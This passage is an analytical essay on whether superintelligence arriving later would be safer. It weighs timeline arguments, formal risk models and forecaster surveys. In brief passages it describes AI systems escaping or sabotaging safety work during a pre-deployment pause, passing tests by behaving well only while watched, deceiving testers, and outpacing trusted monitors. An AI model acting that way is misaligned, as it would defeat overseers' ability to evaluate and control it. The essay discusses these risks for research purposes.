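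The early years also determine how many people are ready when the late ones begin. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and about six to 55 times as large by 2045. Forethought warns, though, that movements can also fizzle out, drift or lose their money. Six times as many experienced researchers could get more done in the final two years, even if each of them had spent the preceding decade on the wrong kind of system.

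Some early work also applies to later systems. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots, without needing to know what kind of system would eventually matter. Companies later used the method to turn language models into usable assistants.

The last-years argument works best for years like 2013, when the dangerous kind of system was unknown. It is less clear that the argument applies to the years after 2026, because the value of a delay could depend on what causes it. If superintelligence descends from today's language models, the valuable years have already begun, and an arrival in 2035 instead of 2030 would add five more of them. If language models stall and somebody discovers a different kind of AI in the 2040s, the fifteen extra years might include hardly any valuable ones.

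### Systems that learn from human text

Leike's recollection also suggests that an early superintelligence might be easier to align. In the passage that Hadshar and Lintz quote, he says language models arrive "preloaded" with a lot of human knowledge, including what people value, and don't start out as agents with goals of their own. An agent trained from scratch on games would not know what a promise or an injury is, so its developers would have to teach it to understand human society before they could teach it to care about what people value.

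Forethought makes a similar point with the strategy game StarCraft. It would be much harder to instill human goals in a system trained only to win such games than in a model that has read what humans write. A superintelligence that arrives soon will probably come from today's kind of AI, while one that arrives in 2045 may come from a kind that nobody has designed yet. If today's kind is unusually safe, that is a reason to expect R(t) to rise with t.

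But a system can understand human values without adopting them. A con artist usually understands his victim's values well. A system's knowledge of people makes it easier for developers to specify what they want, because they can ask for honesty without first defining it. But the same knowledge would help a misaligned system tell its supervisors what they hope to hear. Companies have also partly returned to the older kind of training. They now reward language models for completing coding tasks and solving mathematical problems, so a superintelligence built in 2030 might combine a language model's knowledge of people with habits it learned by earning rewards.

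A later kind of AI might also be safer than the present one. Some people who debated Christiano in 2023 thought large, general language models were among the worse options for safety. They would have preferred AI that splits a problem into parts for smaller systems to solve, although they agreed that pure game-playing agents would be even worse than language models. The case for early arrival depends on today's systems being safer than whatever would replace them, and nobody yet knows what that would be.

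Forethought considers the safety of present systems the most convincing reason to think early arrival is less dangerous, but still thinks it "quite likely" that the risk of AI takeover is lower on longer timelines. It compares scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and expects superintelligence to come somewhat later. In the 2027 scenario, few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI, no binding international agreement exists, and people have little time to use human-level AI for safety work before superintelligence arrives. By 2035, society has had about a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. By 2045, AI has long been part of the economy, and researchers have had about twenty more years to work out what to do.

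It gives three reasons for expecting less risk later: more money and people will have gone into safety, science will have advanced by another eight to eighteen years, and takeoff will probably be slower. Slower takeoff matters because many plans for preventing a takeover use a weaker, trusted AI to supervise a stronger, untrusted one, for example by checking its code for hidden flaws or watching for attempts to escape. This can work if the stronger model is only slightly better. If AI improves enormously within a few months, the trusted model will be far behind the one it has to supervise.

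Forethought calls the work a rough research note and gives no probability of takeover for any of the three dates. Its two contributors instead estimate how good the future would be if no takeover happened. They put this value 30 to 50% higher for arrival in 2035 than in 2027, and 55 to 90% higher for 2035 than for 2045. The decline after 2035 comes mainly from the growing influence of authoritarian governments, particularly China's, and not from misalignment. The contributors say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

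Forethought's judgment about takeover risk is better supported than its figures, because the reasons for it don't depend on guesses about Chinese politics. But the judgment depends partly on expecting late arrival to bring a slower takeoff, and OpenAI expected late arrival to bring a faster one.

### Spare computing power and fewer competitors

OpenAI expected a slower takeoff from early AGI because less spare computing power would be available. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a 2024 essay, described what the alternative might look like. Suppose investors had ignored AI for another twenty years while the price of computing halved every two to three years. Computing power that would cost $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion. When somebody finally tried a large neural network, they could afford to build many generations of models in quick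 succession. In reality, developers have had to wait for new chips and data centres before building each generation, so researchers could study one before the next arrived.

OpenAI's second argument was that coordination would be easier if advanced AI arrived early. Writing in 2023, Hadshar and Lintz pointed out that only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and that most accepted that AI could be dangerous. Training also took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Over time, more companies might catch up or split off from existing ones, Chinese developers might join them, and training might become cheap enough to hide. A few cautious companies could agree to slow down at a critical moment more easily than many rivals in hostile countries.

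Hadshar and Lintz concede that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have as much time during takeoff and more time before it. In their reconstruction, early arrival therefore helps only if it raises the chance of a slow takeoff by enough to outweigh the years lost.

One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Another replied with invented odds. In a world where takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, he put the chance of survival at 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. In a world where spare computing power matters and alignment is merely tricky, speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25% with speeding up and 3% without. The calculation shows how early arrival could be safer on average even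 if it doesn't help in the worst case. But nearly all of the result comes from the jump from 5% to 50%, for which he gave no evidence.

Companies' efforts to reach AGI early can also weaken the coordination argument. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's essay, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one commenter accepted that short timelines could help coordination in principle, but thought that the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and intensified the race. If a company gets to AGI sooner by showing everyone how valuable AI is, it attracts competitors, and early arrival was supposed to be safe because those competitors would not yet be in the race.

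Having few developers helps only if they are willing to stop. OpenAI has kept that possibility open in *AI progress and recommendations*, which describes safety research as a way to inform decisions such as whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches AI that can improve itself. Forethought accepts part of the coordination argument. It thinks safety researchers have unusually close ties to the companies now in the lead and would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. It also considers China about as likely as the United States to be ahead by 2045. But inspectors and treaties take years to set up, so early arrival could mean an agreement with fewer parties but no way to check whether they keep it.

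OpenAI also wanted a slow takeoff so that society would have time to adapt. Altman has since become less confident that society will adapt quickly. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that in August 2026 he said the economy had far more inertia than he had expected, and that the industry, himself included, had been too ambitious about AI timelines. If he is right about the inertia, a takeoff of two or three years would help institutions less than he hoped in 2023.

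### Two opposite predictions about takeoff

Forethought gives two reasons for thinking that if AI arrives early, takeoff is more likely to be fast. The first concerns how AI could speed up its own development, which it could do by writing better software, designing better chips or producing more chips. Better software can spread in days, while a chip factory takes years to build. Software research is also likely to be the first of the three that AI can automate. An early intelligence explosion would therefore probably come from better software and be quick, while a later one is more likely to depend on building chip factories and be slower.

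The second reason is that the time until AGI and the time from AGI to superintelligence both depend on how difficult, expensive and slow each improvement in AI is. If improvements come easily, both periods will be short.

Forethought treats the arrival date as evidence about how difficult AI progress is. OpenAI holds that difficulty fixed and considers what happens if people start sooner or later. Both can be right. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 in an easy world, with a takeoff lasting six months, and in 2044 in a hard world, with a takeoff lasting four years. Then suppose governments ban large training runs for five years, but chip factories keep working. In the easy world, AGI arrives in 2033, and the chips that have piled up cut takeoff to three months. In the hard world, it arrives in 2049, and takeoff lasts three years. The ban made takeoff faster in both worlds, as OpenAI would predict.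 But somebody who learns only that AGI arrived early should expect a fast takeoff, as Forethought predicts, because early arrival suggests the easy world.

Forethought's comparison is the relevant one for estimating how dangerous superintelligence would be if it arrived in 2030. The arrival date is informative partly because it reflects how hard superintelligence was to build. When deciding whether to cause a delay, OpenAI's comparison is relevant. A person can therefore believe both that early superintelligence would be more dangerous and that a badly designed pause would add to the danger.

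The effect of a delay depends on what is delayed. One participant in the discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* suggested imagining that everyone on Earth hibernates for twenty years and then carries on from where they stopped. AGI would come twenty years later, and takeoff would be just as fast as before. He also suggested imagining a century of progress in every field happening overnight. AGI would come tomorrow, and takeoff would last one day. The arrival date alone therefore doesn't determine how fast takeoff is. Delay creates an overhang only if chips keep accumulating while something else, such as a missing algorithm or a legal ban, holds AI back.

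Forethought's link can also fail. If superintelligence needs one new idea and nobody has it until 2045, the late date is little evidence of how hard the remaining steps are. Chips would be abundant by then, so takeoff could be very fast. The link is more likely to hold if AI advances through many small improvements. Forethought's note gives general reasoning for the link but no data.

### What the computing build-out changed

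OpenAI made its overhang argument in February 2023. A year later, Altman was seeking investors for a vast expansion of chip manufacturing, with $7 trillion under discussion. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that the two were inconsistent, because a company worried that spare computing power makes takeoff dangerous should not be trying to create much more of it. A later note by the same author said that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025, and that the rest of the industry was also spending enormous sums on data centres.

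Whether all this building increases the overhang depends on what "overhang" means. One commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* used it to mean how much room developers have to scale up quickly once they find a method that works. He was puzzled by OpenAI's argument because companies in 2023 were spending much less than they could have. A breakthrough then might have set off a rush of investment and a jump in capability. The build-out has since used up some of that room, which makes early arrival a little safer in this sense.

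Others use "overhang" to mean existing computing power that a new algorithm could use immediately. The build-out has made this kind of overhang larger. An AI system that learned to do AI research in 2030 would have far more chips to run copies of itself on than people expected in 2023, and a more efficient design could spread across those chips within days.

A commenter who worked on AI chips defended the expansion, saying that companies were designing the new chips for one type of neural network and that the chips would probably run a very different design badly. He added that developers would be using the chips from the day they were installed and would notice problems as their models grew. His opponent replied that someone who wants fewer red cars should not welcome a hundred new factories for blue ones. Specialised chips give some protection against a new kind of AI, but none against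 a more efficient version of the current kind, which is the more likely route to superintelligence by 2030.

The build-out has therefore weakened OpenAI's case for early arrival, but it has not created a case for late arrival. Chips would no longer be scarce if AGI came in 2030, but they might be even more plentiful by 2045 if companies keep buying them. If investors stop funding construction, the existing chips will wear out or become obsolete within several years. A superintelligence that arrives after such a slump could have less spare computing power to expand into than one that arrives at the height of the boom.

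## Formal models of risk by arrival date

Formal models quantify the effect of arrival date on risk, which the arguments for and against the claim don't do. Each model gives the risk for arrival at time t as a formula, R(t), so anyone can enter a starting risk and a rate of safety progress and calculate the risk for arrival in three years or in thirteen. Nobody has measured either input, so all the numbers in these models and in the calculations that follow are illustrative.

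### The same number of points every year

In the simplest model, the risk falls by the same number of percentage points for each year superintelligence is delayed. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligence arriving that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. This gives R(t) = 50 − t, where R is the risk in percent and t is the number of years after 2022. The risk is 42% for arrival in 2030, 27% for arrival in 2045 and zero from 2072.

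McAleese chose 50% as a value between two estimates of the risk. He thought the risk could be 90% or higher if nobody had done any alignment work. For the lower estimate, he used Toby Ord's figure of 10% for this century, which already accounts for a serious effort to make AI safe. By 2022 researchers had done some alignment work, but not much.

He named three influences on how fast the risk would fall. Progress slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first, but it speeds up as the field grows. Research also becomes more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are experimenting on the right kind of system. He guessed that these influences would roughly cancel out, so the risk would fall at a constant rate.

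A reviewer would have been very surprised if reducing the risk from 50% to 49% took about as long as reducing it from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The first step removes a fiftieth of the risk, while the second removes half. McAleese replied that he had expected growth in the field and the rising relevance of its work to offset the diminishing returns, but that he might have underestimated them.

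He had also written that even if progress were uneven, its average rate would still be linear. That is true of any curve that falls from 50% to zero in fifty years, but the average doesn't determine how much the risk differs between two dates within those years. If nearly all the progress came before 2030, or nearly all of it after 2045, 2030 and 2045 would be about equally risky.

The rate at which the risk falls matters as much as the shape of the decline. McAleese considered an estimate within a factor of ten good enough because he wanted to compare AI with dangers such as asteroids, which are many thousands of times less likely to end civilisation. That is too imprecise for comparing arrival dates. If the risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point a year, it is 49.2% in 2030 and 47.7% in 2045. If it falls by ten points a year, researchers finish in 2027 and the risk is zero at both dates.

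### The same share of the remaining risk

The reviewer's objection no longer applies if each year of safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models risk this way in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His formula is R(t) = R0 × (1 − r)^t, where R(t) is the risk if superintelligence arrives in t years, R0 is the risk if it arrived today, and r is the share of the remaining risk removed each year. Bostrom uses this curve to work out when a launch would be best for people now alive, given that superintelligence might also save many of them from dying of other causes, but the curve can be used without his answer to that separate question.

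With R0 at 50% and r at 5%, the risk falls by 2.5 percentage points in the first year and by about 1.6 in the tenth. It is about 43% after three years and 30% after ten, compared with 47% and 40% in the linear model. After fifty years it is about 4%, compared with zero in the linear model.

In this model, arriving fifteen years later multiplies the risk by 0.95^15, or about 0.46, whatever the starting risk. A pessimist who starts at 95% gets 74% for arrival in five years and 34% for arrival in twenty. An optimist who starts at 4% gets 3.1% and 1.4%. Both conclude that the later arrival is a little less than half as dangerous.

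The result depends mainly on r, the rate at which safety progress reduces the risk each year. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99%, some of which he calls perhaps unrealistically extreme. He labels 1% "very slow" and 10% "moderate" but does not argue that any particular rate is correct. If the starting risk is 50% and r is 5%, the risk is 21 percentage points higher if AI arrives in five years than if it arrives in twenty. At 0.1%, the difference is less than one point because the risk barely falls in either period. At 50%, it is less than two points because the risk has already fallen to 1.6% after five years. The arrival date therefore matters most at intermediate rates of safety progress and hardly matters at very low or very high ones.

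In Bostrom's model, catastrophe means human extinction caused by AI. He thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so in his view the chance of misalignment could be higher than the risk in the formula. If misaligned superintelligence kills everyone half the time, a 30% risk of extinction means a 60% risk of misalignment. Both risks would still fall at the same proportional rate if that fraction stayed constant.

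### A burst of progress once AGI exists

If r is constant, a year of research in 2027 removes the same share of the risk as a year spent with a finished AGI. Bostrom doubts this, for much the same reason as people who think only the last years before arrival matter, so he divides time into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment.

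In Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they don't know exactly how the real system will work. In Phase 2 they have the real system, so they can run it in a restricted environment, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own research. At this point Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" that fades as researchers use up the most promising ideas.

The formula multiplies the effects of the stages together: R = R0 × (1 − r1)^t1 × (1 − r2)^t2 and so on, where each r is the yearly rate in one stage and each t is the time spent in it. The scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* use these rates:

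| Stage | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| Return to the earlier pace | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Slow fundamental research | Unlimited | 2% |

The rate of 70% a year lasts less than four months, so it removes only about 30% of the risk. Seven years of Phase 1 research at 5% a year would remove the same amount.

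A pause before deployment can make an early arrival of AGI safer than a late one. Suppose the risk of misalignment starts at 50% and each year of progress cuts it by 5% of its current value. If AGI arrives after three years, the risk is about 43%, and a one-year pause that halves it leaves about 21%. If AGI arrives after thirteen years and developers deploy it at once, the risk is about 26%, even though deployment comes nine years later than in the first case.

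Assuming that a one-year pause halves the risk slightly overstates its effect. At Bostrom's rates, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and at 25% a year for the other 0.7, which removes about 43% of it. The early arrival then ends at about 24% risk instead of 21%, still below the late arrival's 26% without a pause. These figures assume that risk falls by 5% a year before AGI exists. Bostrom also uses 10%, and at that rate the order reverses, with the early arrival ending at about 21% with a pause and the late arrival at about 13% without one.

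The comparison also gives a pause only to the early arrival. If both get a year, the late one ends at about 15%, well below 24%. At a rate of 5%, the late arrival needs only about a two-week pause to be as safe as the early one with a full year. The phases therefore make the length of the pause very important, and early arrival is safer only if it brings a longer pause.

Early arrival could just as well bring a shorter pause. Bostrom writes that any lead the front-runner now has is a few months. A two-month pause, which would use up the leading company's whole lead in *AI 2027*, would lower the risk after three years of progress only from 43% to about 35%. If arrival in three years came with that two-month pause and arrival in thirteen years came with a full year's pause, the gap in risk between them would be about 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 if both had a year.

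The formula also puts all the risk at the moment of launch, so the pause carries no danger from the system that researchers are studying. Bostrom considers other dangers that might grow during the pause, such as new bioweapons or a war between major powers. But a misaligned AGI could also escape while researchers were testing it, or sabotage the safety work they asked it to help with. If there were a 10% chance of this in a one-year pause, the total risk from early arrival would be about 32% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.24 ≈ 0.32). Early arrival would then be riskier than waiting thirteen years and launching without a pause.

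### What safety tests add

Safety work can make a system less dangerous, and it can also help people judge how dangerous the system is. A single rate of progress combines these two effects, so Bostrom builds another model that separates them.

In this model, the true risk when AGI first becomes available is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers it, following the same stages as before, and researchers run a new test each time they have removed another fifth of the risk. The chance that a system fails a test equals its true risk, so a system with a true risk of 80% fails 80% of the time. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the risk levels that made the result likely.

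The seven starting values average 50%. If researchers tested the system at that point, a pass would lower the estimated risk to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 50%. The test lowers the actual risk only if people respond to a failure by holding the system back and working on it further.

A pass is also weak evidence about moderate risks. A system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes them. Bostrom says such tests are better at identifying systems that are clearly terrible. They would be weaker still against an AI system that recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. If every system passed, a pass would leave the estimate unchanged at 50%.

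The tests are timed by progress rather than by date, so when they occur depends on the stage. Removing a fifth of the risk takes about ten weeks during the first burst, but more than four years when risk falls by 5% a year. A short pause soon after AGI arrives would therefore provide more information than a much longer pause later.

Bostrom compares the results with and without tests in eight scenarios. Testing lowers the average risk at launch by as much as 3.6 percentage points, from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario it raises the risk by 1.5 points, because good test results lead the decision-maker to launch about two years sooner. That increase comes from Bostrom's assumption that waiting also does harm. A decision-maker who cared only about the risk from AI would use the same information to reduce it.

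### A fixed problem of unknown difficulty

The models so far start with a risk and reduce it as time passes. Another way is to derive the risk from the difficulty of alignment. Suppose that aligning a superintelligence takes a fixed amount of work, D, and succeeds if the work people do before it arrives, E, is greater than D. D is the same whatever the arrival year, as some opponents of the claim insist, but people don't know its value. The risk is then the probability that D is greater than E.

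The approach comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher who set it out in 2014 in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He had in mind one-off problems whose difficulty people can't guess to within an order of magnitude, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. As a rough test, he suggested that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty.

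For such problems he proposed spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the difficulty is as likely to be between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. He admitted that this is never exactly right, but thought it was easy to calculate with and a reasonable approximation over the middle of the range.

Suppose the required effort, D, is between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years and is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. The risk is then 1 − log10(E)/6, where E is the total effort. It is about 42% after 3,000 researcher-years and 32% after 12,000. Each doubling of total effort lowers the risk by about five percentage points, whether from 100 to 200 researcher-years or from 100,000 to 200,000.

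Converting research effort into dates requires assuming how many people will be working. A steady 600 researchers would reach 3,000 researcher-years in five years and 12,000 in twenty, so the risk would be 10 percentage points lower with arrival in twenty years than in five. If the 600 grew by 25% a year, they would reach about 4,900 researcher-years in five years and about 206,000 in twenty. The risk would then be 38% with arrival in five years and 11% with arrival in twenty, a difference of 27 points.

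The reviewer found McAleese's straight line believable only if growth was exponential, and this model shows why. When total effort grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, so the risk falls by a constant number of points. Growth of about 15% a year produces McAleese's fall of one point a year. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If alignment effort grew at the same rate and kept doing so, the risk would fall by between 0.7 and 1.6 points a year. McAleese's guess is therefore less odd than it seemed to the reviewer, though it requires the field to keep growing for decades.

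The range of possible difficulties matters just as much. Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on the problem and know they haven't solved it. Cotton-Barratt would rule out difficulties below 1,000 and spread their probability over the rest of the range. The risk becomes 84% at a total of 3,000 researcher-years and 64% at 12,000, so the risk at each date and the difference between the two risks are about twice as large as before. This update makes sense only if people would have recognised success. They would recognise a working fusion reactor, but nobody can check an alignment method on a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

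The problem might also have no solution. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of teleportation, which may be physically impossible. It also says the logarithmic pattern doesn't fit repetitive work, such as paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where twice the money removes about twice as much. If there is a 20% chance that no amount of work can align a superintelligence, the original risks of 42% and 32% rise to 54% and 46%. Extra time then helps less because it can't reduce that 20%.

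Alignment may not be a single problem either. In this model a partial solution has no value, but in practice it might make some systems safe. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt considered areas with many separate problems, such as a research field, where solving one is useful even if the others remain unsolved.

The model also treats all researcher-years as interchangeable, so it gives the same risk for 600 people working for twenty years as for 12,000 people working for one. If Soares is right that some of the research has to be done in sequence, the risk also depends on how many years are available for it.

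AI systems could weaken the link between total alignment effort and arrival date even more than a hiring spree could. Suppose they add the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years of useful alignment work in the final months, whenever those months come. Total effort is then 103,000 researcher-years if AI arrives in five years and 112,000 if it arrives in twenty. The risk is 16.5% at five years and 15.8% at twenty, so fifteen more years of human work lower it by less than one percentage point. We would need experiments, not this formula, to find out whether AI can do that much useful alignment work.

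### Why the models cannot test the claim

The same pair of dates gives very different results in the different models:

| Model | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 20 years | What drives the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one point a year | 45% | 30% | Progress never slows down |
| Proportional, 5% a year | 39% | 18% | The yearly rate stays at 5% |
| Phases, 5% a year and a one-year pause | 22% | 10% | Both arrivals get the same pause |
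| Unknown difficulty, 600 researchers | 42% | 32% | The range of difficulty and the size of the field |
| Unknown difficulty, with 100,000 AI researcher-years added | 16.5% | 15.8% | AI labour swamps human labour |

Late arrival is safer in every row, but the rows should not be counted as five separate pieces of evidence for the claim. In the first three models, entering a positive rate of progress amounts to assuming that risk falls with time. In the other two, total effort can only grow, so risk can only fall or stay level. None of the five includes anything that gets worse over time, so none could have shown that early arrival was safer with everything else held equal.

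Opponents of the claim think later systems might be harder to align, for instance because they no longer learn mainly from human text. Suppose this raises the risk by 3% of its current value each year, while safety research lowers it by 5%. After ten years, a starting risk of 50% falls to about 40%, compared with 30% from safety research alone. If later systems instead raise the risk by 6% a year, it climbs to about 54% and early arrival is safer, so adding one invented rate can reverse the model's conclusion.

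The formulas also assume that the arrival date can change while everything else stays the same. Bostrom acknowledges that there is no simple way to change only the date, and that attempts to change it could alter much else, for example by building up a compute overhang. An early arrival would also be evidence about how easy AI progress is and how hard companies are racing, which a curve for a single world does not reflect.

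Even the arrival of superintelligence would provide little evidence about which curve was right, because it would happen only once, and a risk of 43% and a risk of 30% are each compatible with catastrophe or no catastrophe. Researchers can measure some of the inputs in advance, such as how many people work on alignment or how often each new model deceives its testers. To estimate r from those measurements, they would also need to know how much a fall in deception during tests lowers the chance of catastrophe from a system that nobody has built.

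## What forecasters and surveys say about risk by arrival date

Nobody has measured how much each extra year lowers the risk, but forecasters can still guess. Researchers often ask people when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe, but rarely how the second answer depends on the first. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, said he knew of no earlier survey that had asked this. In September 2022 he posted five questions about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, each for AGI arriving in a different period.

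Lifland put the overall risk at about 50% and divided the other 50% among three kinds of success. In 10% of all cases, alignment is fairly easy and common-sense precautions are enough. In another 20%, researchers succeed through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems. In the last 20%, success requires both this technical work and a slowdown by governments and companies, which gives researchers plenty of time with systems that are useful to study but cannot yet cause a catastrophe.

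He thought the date would hardly matter in the first case. It would matter most in the second, because a later arrival leaves more time for technical work and for training researchers, although it might also mean less time with strong systems. In the third case, he wasn't sure a later date would help at all. It would probably bring more warning shots, but the companies in the lead by then might not care about alignment, which would make coordination harder.

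From this he guessed that the risk would be 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, 60% for 2025 to 2030, 55% for the 2030s, 50% for 2040 to 2060 and 45% after 2060. He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

Lifland gave only a 9% chance of AGI before 2030, and his risk estimates for five arrival periods averaged 50.45%. Someone could accept his estimate for each period but expect AGI much sooner, with a 60% chance of arrival between 2025 and 2030, 30% in the 2030s and 10% between 2040 and 2060. Their overall risk estimate would be 57.5%. On Lifland's numbers, even this large a shift toward earlier AGI adds only about seven percentage points to the risk.

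### Individual slopes

About 40 other people entered their own estimates. The table gives a few of them, in percent.

| Participant | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Eli Lifland | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 53 | 41 | 30 | 28 |
| sbowman | 18 | 15 | 35 | 45 |
| Katja Grace | 12 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Quintin Pope | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

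Thirty-nine entries cover both 2025–2030 and the period after 2060, but one is a duplicate because Kokotajlo voted on two forums without realising that they shared a poll. Of the remaining 38, 36 give a lower risk for the later period. The median risk falls from 72% to 34%, and the typical participant thought arrival in the earlier period was a little more than twice as dangerous. Two other entries have nearly the same username and may come from one person, but removing either barely changes the medians.

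The participants disagreed far more about how dangerous AGI is than about whether it gets safer with time. Kokotajlo's estimate for 2025–2030 is fifteen times Pope's. Yet Kokotajlo thought early arrival was 1.8 times as dangerous as late arrival, and Pope thought 1.5 times. Bostrom's proportional model gives this pattern when people agree on the yearly rate of safety progress but start from different risks. The declines differ much more in percentage points, with Kokotajlo's estimate falling by 40 and Pope's by two.

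The estimates also give a rough idea of the rate that Bostrom left open. If "2025–2030" is taken as mid-2027 and "after 2060" as 2070, a fall from 72% to 34% is a decline of just under 2% a year. That is closer to the 1% Bostrom calls very slow than to the 10% he calls moderate. But Kokotajlo's estimate stops falling after 2040–2060, and Greenblatt's drops by only two more points. They may have thought that extra decades eventually stop helping, though neither explained his figures on the thread.

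The two participants whose estimates rise are sbowman, who goes from 18% for 2025–2030 to 45% after 2060, and matthew.vandermerwe, who goes from 36% to 63%. The lowest estimate from sbowman is for AGI arriving in the 2030s. They gave no reasons either, but someone who expects later AI to be less familiar in kind, or to come from more competitors, could reach similar numbers.

The result of thirty-six against two is lopsided, but it comes from people who chose to answer a poll on forums where many readers already worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how much self-selection can matter. Before the event, at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly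 and AI advanced in between, but people who attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it. Self-selection clearly inflates estimates of the level of risk. It could also inflate the estimated slope between arrival date and risk, if people who accept the usual arguments about lack of time are more likely to take part.

The poll's design may also have encouraged participants to give different risk estimates for different periods. Its title was about how risk varies with timelines, and participants answered for several periods in a row, so anyone who gave the same number each time might have felt they had misunderstood the question. A fairer test would be to ask some people only about 2025–2030 and others only about the years after 2060, then compare their answers.

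One participant asked Lifland which definition of AGI he was using, and nobody answered, so the estimates may refer to quite different systems. The poll also measured catastrophe rather than misalignment, and Lifland thought the first misaligned AGI might not be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

### A forecast nobody will collect on

In October 2022, Kokotajlo reported on the thread that the forecasting site Metaculus had its own version of the question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). By November 2025, the forecasts of that risk were 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099.

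This decline is steeper than the thread's, and most of it comes early. The risk falls by about 7% of its value a year between the middle of the first period and the middle of the 2030s, by about 4% a year from then to 2050, and hardly at all after that. On these numbers, a delay from 2028 to 2035 would do much more good than a delay from 2050 to 2080. That contradicts a common assumption behind the opposing view, that a few extra years wouldn't matter.

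Metaculus normally rewards accurate forecasters with points and a public track record, but this question resolves in January 2125, when a forecaster aged 30 in 2025 would be 129. Even someone who cared about a posthumous score would have little reason to be honest about extinction, because nobody would be left to award points if it happened. Suppose the penalty is the square of the error and a forecaster believes the risk is 50%. If humanity survives, an honest forecast receives a penalty of 0.25 and a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001. If humanity dies out, neither receives a penalty, so forecasting 1% has the lower expected penalty.

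Prediction markets have the same problem. A commenter on *AI doom markets* pointed out that traders can't profit from many such markets when the answer is yes, so the markets work more like polls in which people with more play money get more votes.

An incentive to understate the chance of extinction would lower the forecast for every period, but it wouldn't obviously change how the forecasts vary with arrival date. A more serious problem is that AGI can first arrive in only one of the periods. If it arrives in 2029, we can never test the forecasts for the 2030s or the 2050s, so we can't check the predicted difference in risk between periods.

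Other forecasts on the same site are far lower. In October 2025, 142 forecasters gave a 2% chance of extinction on the question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Extinction within five years is a much narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, which might leave people alive or come decades after AGI. Even so, someone who accepts both 2% and 50% has to believe that nearly all the danger comes from catastrophes that leave survivors or happen later. It seems more likely that different people answered the two questions, or that few of them checked whether their answers were consistent.

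### What the large surveys asked

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Its main question about catastrophe is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no arrival date specified. It separately asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but it hasn't asked researchers how that timing would change the risk.

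The fourth survey, which AI Impacts took in December 2024 and published in September 2026, has 1,580 respondents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2042, and their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 10%. A year earlier the figures were 2047 and 5%. The mean risk estimate rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest number of people switch from one round number to the next. Researchers had also seen another year of AI systems, which could have made them revise both answers separately. The figures therefore don't establish that researchers became more worried because they expected AI sooner.

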